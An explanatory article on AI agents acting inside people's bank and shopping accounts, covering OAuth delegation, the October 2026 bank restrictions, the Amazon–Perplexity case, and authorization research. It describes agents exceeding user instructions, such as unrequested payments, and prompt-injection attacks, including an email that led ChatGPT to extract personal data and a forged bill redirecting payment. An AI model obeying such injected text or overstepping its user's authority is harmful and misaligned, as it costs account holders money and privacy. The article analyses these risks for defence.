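# Delegated access to personal financial and social accounts by AI agents

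## What it means to let an AI agent use an account

Delegated account access means that a person lets software act inside their own account, such as a bank account, a brokerage account, a mailbox or a social media profile. Increasingly, that software is an AI agent, which can pay an electricity bill where a chatbot could only explain it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI systems that can pursue complex goals on a user's behalf with limited direct supervision, using outside tools and services. In the paper's example, a user asks for holiday travel arrangements, and the agent may browse for recommendations, search for flights and message an airline's chat service to make the booking.

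Automatic payments are much older than AI agents. With a standing order, the customer fixes the payee, amount and date in advance, and the bank repeats the payment until the customer cancels the order. A budgeting app reads balances and transactions and sorts them into categories, but it cannot move money. US banks already give this read-only access to apps such as Quicken, as Mills (2026) notes in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios.

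An agent can view the account, as the app does, and also make payments from it, and it decides the details only when it acts. It uses a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to work out whom to pay, and how much, from emails, bills and web pages. The same request can lead to different steps on different days. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means that the customer cannot check a payment beforehand the way they can check a standing order.

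So far, people use AI for financial advice far more readily than they let it manage their money. *The Money Prompt*, a November 2026 PYMNTS report based on 31,447 US survey responses, found that 24% of consumers had used generative AI for money management in the previous twelve months. The most common tasks were comparing financial products and getting tips on saving, debt or credit, which require no access to an account. Only 16% were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20% in late 2025. But the tools are becoming more widespread. Perplexity, ChatGPT and Claude all added ways to connect financial accounts between April and June 2026, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada have set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Neither source gives the number of people who have let an agent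 make a payment, which is probably much smaller.

### Four ways into an account

An agent can get into an account, or get the power to pay from it, in four ways:

- The customer gives the agent a username and password, and the agent signs in with them.
- The customer signs in, then lets the agent operate the browser in which the account is open.
- The customer approves a connection, and the service issues an access token, a digital key that lets the agent's software use the account without the password.
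- The customer gives the agent a payment credential, such as a card, or a mandate, which is a digitally signed record of what the customer allowed the agent to buy or pay.

Sharing passwords with AI agents drew attention in October 2026, when Axios reported that large US banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts and that several banks had begun to restrict them. Mills told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that, in many of these cases, customers had violated their bank's terms of service by giving their login details to an agent the bank had never vetted.

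How an agent gets access to an account affects where a limit on its use can be enforced. South and colleagues compare two ways of letting an agent buy a flight. In the first, the user types the card number into the conversation and tells the agent to keep to a budget. The card number would still work for a larger sum, so the limit holds only if the model follows the instruction and nobody persuades it not to. In the second, a booking service stores the card securely and enforces its own spending limit. If the agent misunderstands the budget and tries to overspend, the service refuses the payment.

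### The electricity bill

Suppose a tenant has $5,000 in a checking account and a $180 electricity bill, and asks an agent to pay the bill and email the receipt to the landlord. Even this routine errand takes several steps. The agent has to find the bill in the mailbox, read the amount and the company's payment details, enter them at the bank and submit the payment. Then it has to save the receipt, find the landlord's address, attach the right file and send the message.

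The errand can fail in at least four ways.

The agent may pay $1,800 instead of $180 because it dropped a decimal point or mistook a yearly total for the amount due. The money goes to the right company, but the tenant has overpaid by $1,620 and has $3,200 left for the rent and everything else.

The agent may pay exactly $180 to an impostor who has sent a counterfeit bill or a false notice that the company has changed its bank details. The amount looks right on the bank statement, so the tenant may not notice until the real company sends a reminder.

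The agent may pay the bill correctly and then make further payments that nobody asked for. If nothing else blocks these payments, the remaining $4,820 is at risk.

The agent might also make the payment correctly but email the receipt to the wrong person. It picks another contact with the landlord's first name and attaches a folder of bank statements along with the receipt. The tenant's balance is correct, but that contact now has the tenant's financial records.

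### Mistakes without an attacker

Several of these failures can happen without a criminal being involved. An agent can misread a document, as with the lost decimal point. It can also invent a fact, because language models sometimes produce plausible details with no basis in their input. For example, an agent that finds no address for the landlord may fill in one that looks likely. An agent can also overreach, or do more than the user asked, such as paying a gas bill it finds in the same mailbox.

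Evidence of overreach inside real bank accounts is thin. Mills's sources, whom Axios does not name, said that some banks had tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. That independence is uncertain, since the same article reports that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed what an agent did. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. It seems safe to conclude that agents are operating in these accounts, but the banks do not seem to know how often agents exceed their instructions.

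### Prompt injection

An attacker can also cause such failures on purpose. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in a web page, message or listing to steer an agent away from what its user asked. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, with an AI system as the target instead of a person. The attack is possible because a language model receives both the user's request and the contents of an email as text. Developers train their models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, but a model can get this learned distinction wrong.

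OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack was a friendly office email about restructuring plans. A few lines among its ordinary action items claimed that the reader's "assistant tool" had full authorisation to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails. A similar message in the tenant's mailbox might look like a service notice from the electricity company, with a line telling payment assistants to use a new account number.

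A fake invoice that would fool a careful person is ordinary fraud, which existed long before AI agents. But such fraud is getting harder to distinguish from attacks aimed at agents. OpenAI finds that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false context and authority, more than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Filters that try to separate malicious text from harmless text usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie.

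*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and no model withstood every attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced both, and they do better. Anthropic's Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8.

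This is a large improvement, and the risk to a single tenant with a single bill may be very small on any given day. But an attacker can send the same email to many people. If an attack worked on one agent in 200, the lowest rate from the competition, a message that reached 100,000 agents would succeed about 500 times. This figure is only an illustration, because real rates will depend on the model, the task and the quality of the attack.

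The user's wording also affects the risk. OpenAI warns against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. A tenant who names the company to pay and the amount leaves fewer details for a forged notice to supply.

### Irreversible harm

A harm to an individual is irreversible when neither the customer nor the service can restore what was there before. With personal accounts, irreversible harm takes four forms: lost money, disclosed information, destroyed data, and loss of control of the account.

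The size of a mistaken payment is a poor guide to whether it can be recovered. In the electricity-bill case, the $1,620 overpayment went to a real company that knows its customer and can refund the money or credit it to later bills. The $180 sent to the impostor is less likely to be recovered, because it may be gone within the hour.

Sharing information often cannot be undone the way a payment can be refunded. The tenant can ask the wrong recipient to delete the bank statements, but even if the recipient does, nobody can make that person forget the contents or prove that no copy exists. The same is true of a social media post that other users saw before the owner deleted it. An agent might also destroy information the owner needs, for example by permanently deleting the only copy of a lease when told to tidy the mailbox.

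Loss of control means that somebody else can use the account and the customer can no longer shut that person out. An agent could cause this by passing on a password or changing the email address used for password resets. The service may eventually give the account back, but what the intruder did in the meantime may be irreversible. Control of the account is worth more to an attacker than any single payment because it can lead to all the other kinds of harm.

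### Preventing, limiting, undoing and compensating

A safeguard can help the customer in four different ways, and it is easy to credit it with more of them than it delivers.

A safeguard can prevent a harm by stopping the wrong action before it takes effect, as when the bank rejects the impostor's account number, or it can keep the harm small if something does go wrong. If the tenant gives the agent access only to a separate account that holds $300, the agent cannot lose the other $4,700. OpenAI argues for designing agents to limit harm in this way, and compares the problem to customer support. A company that lets its staff grant refunds expects some callers to deceive them, so it gives them rules and also has its computer system cap the refunds, which limits the loss even when an employee believes a dishonest caller.

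Undoing a harm means reversing the action itself, as when the electricity company sends back the $1,620. Compensation leaves the action in place and moves the loss to someone else. If the bank refunds the tenant's $180 out of its own funds, the tenant has the money back, but the impostor still has the original payment and the bank bears the loss. A customer can therefore end up with no loss from an irreversible payment, provided that somebody has a duty to pay and the customer notices in time to claim. Compensation is a much weaker remedy for the misdirected bank statements, because the stranger would still have read them even if a court or a company awarded the tenant some money.

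A bank rule limiting each payment by the agent to $200 would prevent the $1,800 mistake. It would do little against a run of unwanted payments, since after the bill the agent could still make 24 payments of $200 and leave the tenant with $20. The rule would also allow the $180 payment to the impostor, and it would not affect the email to the wrong person.

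## Logging in as the customer or acting for the customer

A bank can limit an agent to $200 per payment only if it can tell the agent's payments from the tenant's. Otherwise, it has to apply the limit to every payment from the account, including the rent, or to none of them.

In impersonation, the agent uses the customer's own login or session, so the service can't distinguish the agent from the customer. In delegation, the service can tell them apart and limit the agent separately. Impersonation here refers to what the service receives and need not involve fraud, since the customer may have shared the password willingly.

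### What the bank's computers see

When the tenant signs in, the bank checks the username and password, and often a one-time code. It then sends the browser a session cookie, a string of characters that the browser returns with every later request. The bank treats any request that carries this cookie as coming from the tenant. An agent that has the password can sign in the same way and receive the same kind of cookie. If the bank asks for a one-time code, the tenant can pass it to the agent. If the agent signs in at 10:02 and pays $180 at 10:04, the bank's records will show that the tenant did both.

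Budgeting apps relied on shared passwords long before AI agents did. In screen scraping, an app signs in as the customer, downloads the pages that the bank designed for people, and picks out the balances and transactions from the layout. The app only reads the account, but the password would also let it make payments, so the customer has to trust it not to. A redesigned page can break a screen scraper. An AI agent copes much better with a redesign because it can look for the balance as a person would, and it can find the payment button in the same way.

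An agent can also work in a browser where the customer has already signed in. This keeps the password from the agent and the company that runs it, so the agent cannot sign in again after the session ends. But while the session lasts, the agent can do nearly everything the customer can.

Banks have some clues that software, rather than the customer, is using an account. The device may be unfamiliar, the connection may come from a data centre, or a form may be filled in faster than a person can type. These clues are weakest when the agent runs in the customer's usual browser, laptop and home connection. The clues are also inconclusive, and a bank that guesses wrong can lock out a customer who is only using a password manager or a screen reader.

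### A token that names the user and the agent

With delegation, the tenant signs in at the bank and approves the agent there, and the bank issues an access token to the agent. The token contains short statements known as claims. The "sub" claim (for subject) names the person whose account it is, and the "act" claim (for actor) names whoever is acting for that person:

```
{
  "sub": "the tenant",
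  "act": { "sub": "the bill-paying agent" }
}
```

The agent sends this token with its request to pay $180. The bank checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, then uses the first claim to find the account and the second to find the rules for this agent. It can then apply the $200 limit to the agent alone and record that the agent made the payment. If the agent passes part of the errand to another agent, a new token can list both of them, one inside the other.

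The "act" claim comes from OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard published in 2020. If a token has only the "sub" claim and no other record of who holds it, the bank again sees only the tenant. Many ordinary access tokens record which app received them, which may be enough when one app runs one agent. The "act" claim matters more when an app runs many agents or hands work to other companies. The token's scope, rather than either claim, lists the kinds of action the agent may take.

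South and colleagues propose a fuller version with three linked tokens, one identifying the user, one describing the agent, and one recording what the user has delegated to it. The OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind a widely used sign-in protocol, took a similar position in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). It recommends that agents prove they are acting on a user's behalf and remain identifiable as separate parties, instead of impersonating the user.

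US bank customers can already get part of this. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that users of Meta's agent Muse can share balances, transactions and investment holdings through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. The tenant's agent could therefore learn that the account holds $5,000 without having the password. But to pay the electricity bill from inside the account, it would usually still have to act as the tenant.

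### The banks' restrictions of October 2026

Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and large US banks began to explain their positions the following month. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call that admitting just any outside agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson later described the policy more narrowly to Hong, saying that JPMorgan turns away agents it detects using customers' banking credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open-banking providers, which connect apps to bank accounts. The bank's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said on the same earnings call that it blocks some credential-sharing services that let agents move money, as reported in EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

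Bank of America followed on 14 October, telling CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and that a person should approve money leaving an account. Citi bars outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or making transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can grant read-only access through certain open-banking providers. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes both positions.

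The Axios report followed on 22 October. Unnamed sources told Mills that Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, and a Chase spokesperson said that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo as banks trying to contain the risk, but did not report that each had found an agent in an account. EconoTimes notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

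The restrictions at JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America are well established, but the report of Morgan Stanley's block rests on unnamed sources. By 28 October, Bank of America was telling customers to stop sharing their banking passwords with AI agents (Collins, 2026, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*).

### The argument for blocking agents

The banks' statements add up to an argument with three premises:

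1. A bank cannot verify which agent is in an account, or whether the customer sent it.
2. It is unclear who must bear the loss if the agent makes a payment that the customer did not want.
3. A bank should not let software move money while it can neither check the software nor tell who is liable for its mistakes.

The banks conclude that they should keep outside agents out for now.

The claim about verification has good support. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, and to distinguish an agent that a customer had authorised from one that had gone rogue. But this difficulty comes largely from impersonation, because a bank that issues its own tokens knows which agent it admitted. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Hong reports that users could place trades through these assistants but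 had to approve them, and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. It seems that a bank can let an agent act for a customer without allowing it to do everything the customer can.

The word "rogue" also covers very different dangers. Hong discusses JPMorgan's decision alongside recent incidents in which agents broke into systems from outside. In one criminal campaign, three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. This campaign is a good reason for a bank to strengthen its defences, but it is poor evidence of how often a customer's own agent will pay the wrong bill.

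Liability is also uncertain. According to Albu, officials believe the law may need clarifying on how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. JPMorgan's executives warned that customers could be liable if an agent with their credentials did something unwanted. The rules on refunds after a customer shares a password are a separate subject, but if the customer bears the loss, blocking agents protects the customer at least as much as the bank.

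The argument is therefore strong against agents that log in with a customer's password and can move money, but it is a weaker reason to exclude every outside agent from every payment. If the bank knew which agent was asking, limited it to $200 and had the tenant approve each payment, much of the uncertainty would disappear. Bank of America wants human approval, which suggests that it could accept an arrangement like this.

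### Deposits and the customer's choice of helper

Critics can reply that the banks also have money at stake. Albu cites the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, who warned in a report that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined annual earnings.

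The tenant's $5,000 earns about $5 a year at the average rate and between $165 and $250 at the higher ones. An agent that moved spare cash every week and returned it before the rent was due could earn most of that difference. Few people would bother to do this by hand, so blocking these agents helps banks keep deposits even though customers can still move their money themselves.

US lenders have told regulators they are concerned that agents could shift idle deposits into better-paying products, and Apollo's economist argued that widespread use of agents could erode the cheap funding that banks use to make loans. That may be a matter for regulators, but it is separate from protecting customers against rogue software, because it would apply even to an agent that never made a mistake.

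The banks' security argument could still be valid even though they also have a financial motive. Their next steps will better show how much each reason matters. JPMorgan says it is building tools to protect customers and will keep outside agents out until those tools are ready. If it then admits agents that identify themselves, including agents that move savings to a competitor, the security explanation will look much stronger. If customers may use only the bank's own assistant, they will depend on an assistant run by a company with little reason to recommend another bank.

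### When the user consents and the platform forbids

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity tests whether a customer's consent is enough when the platform objects. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US federal anti-hacking law) and a similar California law. It alleged that Comet passed itself off as Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*, and that Perplexity refused to stop when asked.

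Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even though users had willingly shared their credentials. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case went on. The Ninth Circuit paused that order the same month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and threw it out on 4 August.

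The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to accessing Amazon's servers, and that the user accessed them, using the assistant as a tool.

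At the hearing in June, Circuit Judge Eric Tung had said that the user might instead be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself, Stockopedia reports. That description fits password sharing better than it fits Comet. If the tenant gives a password to an agent company and the company's own servers sign in to the bank, it is harder to argue that only the tenant has entered the bank's computers. The agent's maker may therefore face different legal consequences for two forms of impersonation that look much the same to the bank.

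McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. But they ruled only on "access" under the hacking laws, on the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead.

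On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law rather than hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

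Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before. It objected that Meta never told it Muse would access the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta has said that Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can use a password without seeing it. This may well reduce the risk that the agent leaks a password, but it does not help Amazon tell the agent from the customer.

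The August ruling lifted a court order against Perplexity, but it did not require Amazon to serve users of Perplexity's Comet browser. A platform that can recognise an agent can still refuse it. Banks are in much the same position, unless a law on financial data gives their customers a stronger right to choose who may act for them. For now, a customer's consent may protect the maker of a browser agent from a claim under the hacking laws, but it does not oblige the bank to accept a payment the agent submits.

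### How an agent can identify itself

A browser identifies itself to a website with a line of plain text, which any program can copy. Signed web requests are much harder to fake. The company behind an agent creates a pair of digital keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. For each request, the agent uses the secret key to sign details such as the web address and the time, and the website checks the signature against the published key. The check fails if someone has altered those details, and each signature expires quickly, so a copied request soon stops working.

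Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, applies this method to shopping. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop looks up the agent's key to confirm that Visa recognises the agent. The signature also shows whether the agent is there to browse or pay. This helps the shop distinguish a customer's agent from other programs that visit its pages.

Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a broader protocol for personal agents called Poppy. Sierra says it covers how an agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and works with a company on any kind of task, from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage. Meta told Hong about Poppy when asked whether Muse could still help with finances if more banks blocked agents.

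For a scheme like this to work, services have to give better treatment to agents that identify themselves than to agents that hide. A bank that blocks every agent that identifies itself may still let in agents that pass for the customer. Delegation also requires limits on what the agent can do. If an agent signed its requests while working in the tenant's logged-in session, the bank would know that an agent was present, but unless the bank also set separate limits for it, the agent could still spend the whole $5,000.

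A signature also doesn't show that the agent is doing what its user asked. Suppose that the tenant's agent treats a counterfeit electricity bill as real. It sends the bank a signed request to pay the impostor $180, with a token that names both the tenant and the agent. The signature is valid, the tenant approved the agent, and the amount is under the limit. The bank has no record of which company the tenant meant to pay, so it lets the payment through. It will at least know afterwards which agent made the payment, and it can refuse that agent's next request without locking the tenant out.

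## What an OAuth permission can and cannot limit

Once a bank can recognise the tenant's agent, it needs a record of what the tenant allowed the agent to do. This is usually a permission under OAuth 2.0, the 2012 internet standard for issuing access tokens. People come across these permissions when a new app sends them to Google's sign-in page and asks to see their calendar. An ordinary OAuth permission limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but not the amount or recipient of a payment, which are the details most likely to go wrong in the electricity-bill case.

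### From the request to the payment

Suppose that the tenant's bank lets outside agents make payments through OAuth, which is still unusual in the US. The payment would then go as follows:

1. The agent's software opens the bank's website in the tenant's browser. The link names the software, the permission it wants and the address to which the bank should send its answer.
2. The tenant signs in on the bank's own page, so the agent never sees the password. A consent screen asks whether this agent may make payments from the checking account.
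3. If the tenant agrees, the bank sends the browser back to the agent's software with an authorisation code, which works once and expires within minutes.
4. The software contacts the bank directly and exchanges the code for an access token. The bank may issue a refresh token as well.
5. The agent asks the bank to pay $180 and attaches the access token. The bank checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers payments, and then sends the money.

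The authorisation code passes through the browser, where another program might copy it. To guard against this, the agent's software generates a random secret at the start and sends the bank only a scrambled form of it. The bank later releases the tokens only to software that can produce the original secret, so a copied code is useless without it.

An access token often lasts an hour or less, but a refresh token can last for months and lets the software obtain new access tokens without asking the tenant again. This is convenient for an agent that pays a bill every month. But if the tenant only wanted to pay one bill in November, the agent may still be able to make payments in March unless the tenant has withdrawn the permission.

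Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If a thief copies the agent's token, the bank will accept the thief's payments until the token expires. A sender-constrained token works only with a secret key that stays with the agent's software. Under DPoP, a 2023 standard for such tokens, the software uses the key to sign a short proof for every request, and the bank refuses any request whose proof does not match the token. This stops a thief who has the token but not the key. It does not help if a forged bill misleads the agent, and neither do the signed requests that identify an agent.

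### A kind of action and an operation

Each entry in an access token's scope, also called a scope, is a short name for a kind of action, such as "read balances" or "transfer". The bank decides what each entry covers. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a kind of action, such as "transfer", from an operation, which includes the details, as in "transfer $100 to Bob".

A token with the "transfer" scope lets the tenant's agent pay the electricity company $180. It also lets the agent pay the company $1,800, pay an impostor $180, or send the whole $5,000 to a stranger. Sharma and colleagues simulated calls that changed the amount or the recipient but kept the same kind of action, and every call passed a scope check. Scopes are much better at ruling out whole kinds of action. An agent that has only the "transfer" scope cannot change the address on the account, even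 if it follows a hidden instruction to do so.

Even choosing the narrowest scope can be difficult. For *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the groupings in the tables where Microsoft and Google list what each permission allows. For some tasks, either of two permissions was enough, but neither was narrower because each allowed something the other did not. To list the account summaries in Google Analytics, for example, an app can use a read-only permission that covers 73 functions in three services, or an editing permission that covers 148 functions in two. Between 30% and 33% of the tasks on Microsoft's Graph service had no single smallest permission, compared with about 3% of Google's. These shares could differ for the tasks people actually give to agents.

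Xu also asked six leading AI models to choose among permissions. In 22% of 1,708 decisions, the model picked a permission even though another was at least as safe on all four of Xu's risk measures. It seems unwise to let an agent choose its own permissions.

### Writing the payment into the permission

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth published in 2023 as RFC 9396, lets software ask for a permission in structured detail. For a bill from an invented company called City Electric, the agent's software could send the bank this request:

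```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "180.00" },
  "creditorName": "City Electric",
  "creditorAccount": { "accountNumber": "000123456" },
  "reference": "November bill"
}]
```

The consent screen could now read "Pay $180.00 to City Electric", and the bank would attach the same details to the token. If the bank enforces them, it will refuse to pay $1,800 or to send the $180 to any other account.

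The request still does not specify how many payments it covers, so the bank has to treat one approval as one payment. Otherwise, the agent could pay the bill 27 times before the $5,000 ran out. The request also has no date. RFC 9396 defines only the general format, and each bank or group of banks defines the fields for a payment. A bank could add a date or a maximum amount, but agents would have to support each bank's version.

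The account number is only as reliable as the bill it came from. If the agent copied it from a counterfeit bill, the request shows the impostor's account number next to the real company's name. The tenant may see nothing wrong on the consent screen and approve the request, and the bank will then enforce the wrong details exactly.

### The argument against finer permissions

Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes can never give an agent exactly the power it needs for a task. Their argument has five premises:

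1. A task such as "transfer $100 to Bob" requires an operation with particular details.
2. A scope permits a kind of action, so it also permits many operations that the task does not require.
3. Narrower scopes cannot cover every combination of details, because amounts can take almost any value and each further detail multiplies the number of scopes.
4. Some details do not exist when the user gives permission. If the task is to pay a quarter of a bank balance, there is no amount until the bank reports the balance.
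5. Users cannot realistically check every operation in a long series, so they turn on automatic approval.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that users should authorise the task itself, and that each service should work out which operations the task requires.

Named scopes do need a separate scope for each combination of payee and amount, so a bank with 1,000 possible payees and 50 price bands would need 50,000 of them. A Rich Authorization Request avoids this because the payee and amount are fields to fill in. Sharma and colleagues reply that every call would then need its own permission, which brings back the constant approvals. But a single $180 bill needs only one approval, which the tenant may be glad to give.

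Amounts that nobody knows in advance are a more serious problem. A bank could set a maximum, but that would still allow payments the task doesn't require. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 limit should not allow an agent to pay $499 when its user asked it to pay $100. Their argument is therefore strongest for tasks with many steps, or with amounts that depend on earlier answers, and fairly weak for one bill whose amount and payee the tenant already knows.

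### Checking each payment against the task

The proposed remedy is PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization). In the paper's main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, but only if the balance is over $1,000.

The user digitally signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks. Chase's own language model translates the text into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the call Chase should expect, which is a transfer to the Citi card equal to a quarter of the Citi balance if that balance exceeds $1,000. Sharma and colleagues call this description a slice.

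The agent now asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 and signs the answer together with a record of the query. The agent then asks Chase to pay $300 and forwards Citi's signed answer. Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance is more than $1,000 and that $300 is a quarter of it, and makes the payment. If an attacker has steered the agent into sending $301, or into paying someone called John, the call does not match the slice, and Chase asks the user whether to go ahead. The agent cannot pass the check with an invented balance, because it cannot forge Citi's signature.

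Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, a set of 100 tasks in banking, office work, messaging, travel and shopping, mostly adapted from an existing security benchmark. They also made 634 calls that the tasks did not justify, by changing amounts and recipients, using unrelated tools or skipping conditions. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. It blocks a call by having the server ask the user for approval, so a careless user could still let a bad payment through.

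Sharma and colleagues had to reword some of the tasks to reach 100 out of 100. Everyday requests often leave out details or refer to a file, and only 71 of the tasks went through in their original wording without a question to the user. One task originally asked the agent to check and update next month's rent payment without giving the new amount, which the reworded version included.

The perfect score against bad calls is also less surprising than it looks, because once a server has the right slice, ordinary code compares every call with it and rejects any call with different details. The experiment really tested whether language models could translate the tasks. GPT-4.1 translated all of them correctly, and three other models correctly translated the smaller sets they received. Much stronger models are now available, so translating clear instructions is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

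PAuth assumes that the server translates the task correctly, that the task is unambiguous, and that the user reads it carefully before signing. A wrong translation usually won't match any of the agent's actions, so the user gets an unnecessary question and no money moves. Sharma and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a wrong translation would happen to match a wrong payment. This is convincing for random errors, but less so if the agent and the bank use similar models that make the same mistake. Both might take "the bill" to mean the yearly total of $1,800, and the bank would then approve the overpayment.

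Ambiguity is a bigger problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that a slice can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for a broader one than the user intended. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which the agent can reduce by restating the task for the user to confirm. "Pay my electricity bill" contains neither an amount nor an account number, so the agent would find both in the mailbox and rewrite the task as "Pay $180 to account 000123456", with the additions highlighted. If the bill is counterfeit, the highlighted account belongs to the impostor. A tenant who does not compare it with an old bill will probably sign, and the payment will match the signed task. PAuth prevents the agent from changing the payee after the tenant signs, but it cannot establish that the payee was correct.

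The scheme would also require each bank to run a language model on every task, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task in the tests. The bank would see the task's full text, so the tenant's bank would learn about the email to the landlord, which it has no need to know about.

### Giving agents less power

Other researchers try to apply least privilege, the principle that software should have only the access its task requires, without asking banks to interpret tasks. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the existing scopes but puts a checkpoint between the agent and the services. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan. Ordinary code then finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, and the user can allow them once, for the session or always. If several sets would work, MiniScope chooses the one that gives access to the fewest functions, which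 is one way to break the ties that Xu found. The checkpoint holds the real access tokens, so the agent cannot bypass it.

In tests with ten applications, including Google Calendar, Slack and Dropbox, MiniScope slowed agents by only 1–6%. Asking a language model to choose the scopes worked less well. Commercial models from 2025 chose the smallest set in 70–83% of cases, and open models did so in 20–34%. Zhu and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's Google Calendar connection asked for access to 12 functions when its advertised features needed five, though OpenAI may have changed this since.

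MiniScope can restrict an agent only as finely as the available scopes allow. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop an attack that changes the details of a permitted call. A tenant who allowed payments would still be exposed to both the $1,800 mistake and the impostor.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that instead divides permissions among several coding agents, which read and change a program's files. Attackers can hide instructions in those files, so CapScope sets the limits of the whole task before any agent opens them. Each helper agent then receives only the permissions for its own step, which can specify details such as the folder it may change. A helper that runs tests may read malicious instructions in the results, but it doesn't have the permission to edit the program that it would need to carry them out.

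Bouras and colleagues planted such instructions in a series of repair jobs. The attacker's action took effect in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the usual arrangements. CapScope's agents still completed about as many repairs as the others, 68 of 75 compared with 68 to 72.

The same division could help with the electricity bill. One agent would read the mailbox and another would make the payment, and neither would have the other's access. A hidden instruction in an email could then no longer trigger a payment directly. But the first agent would still have to pass on an account number, and if it passed on the impostor's, the second agent would use it. To prevent this, the bank could restrict the paying agent to companies that the tenant has paid before.

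### OAuth in the Model Context Protocol

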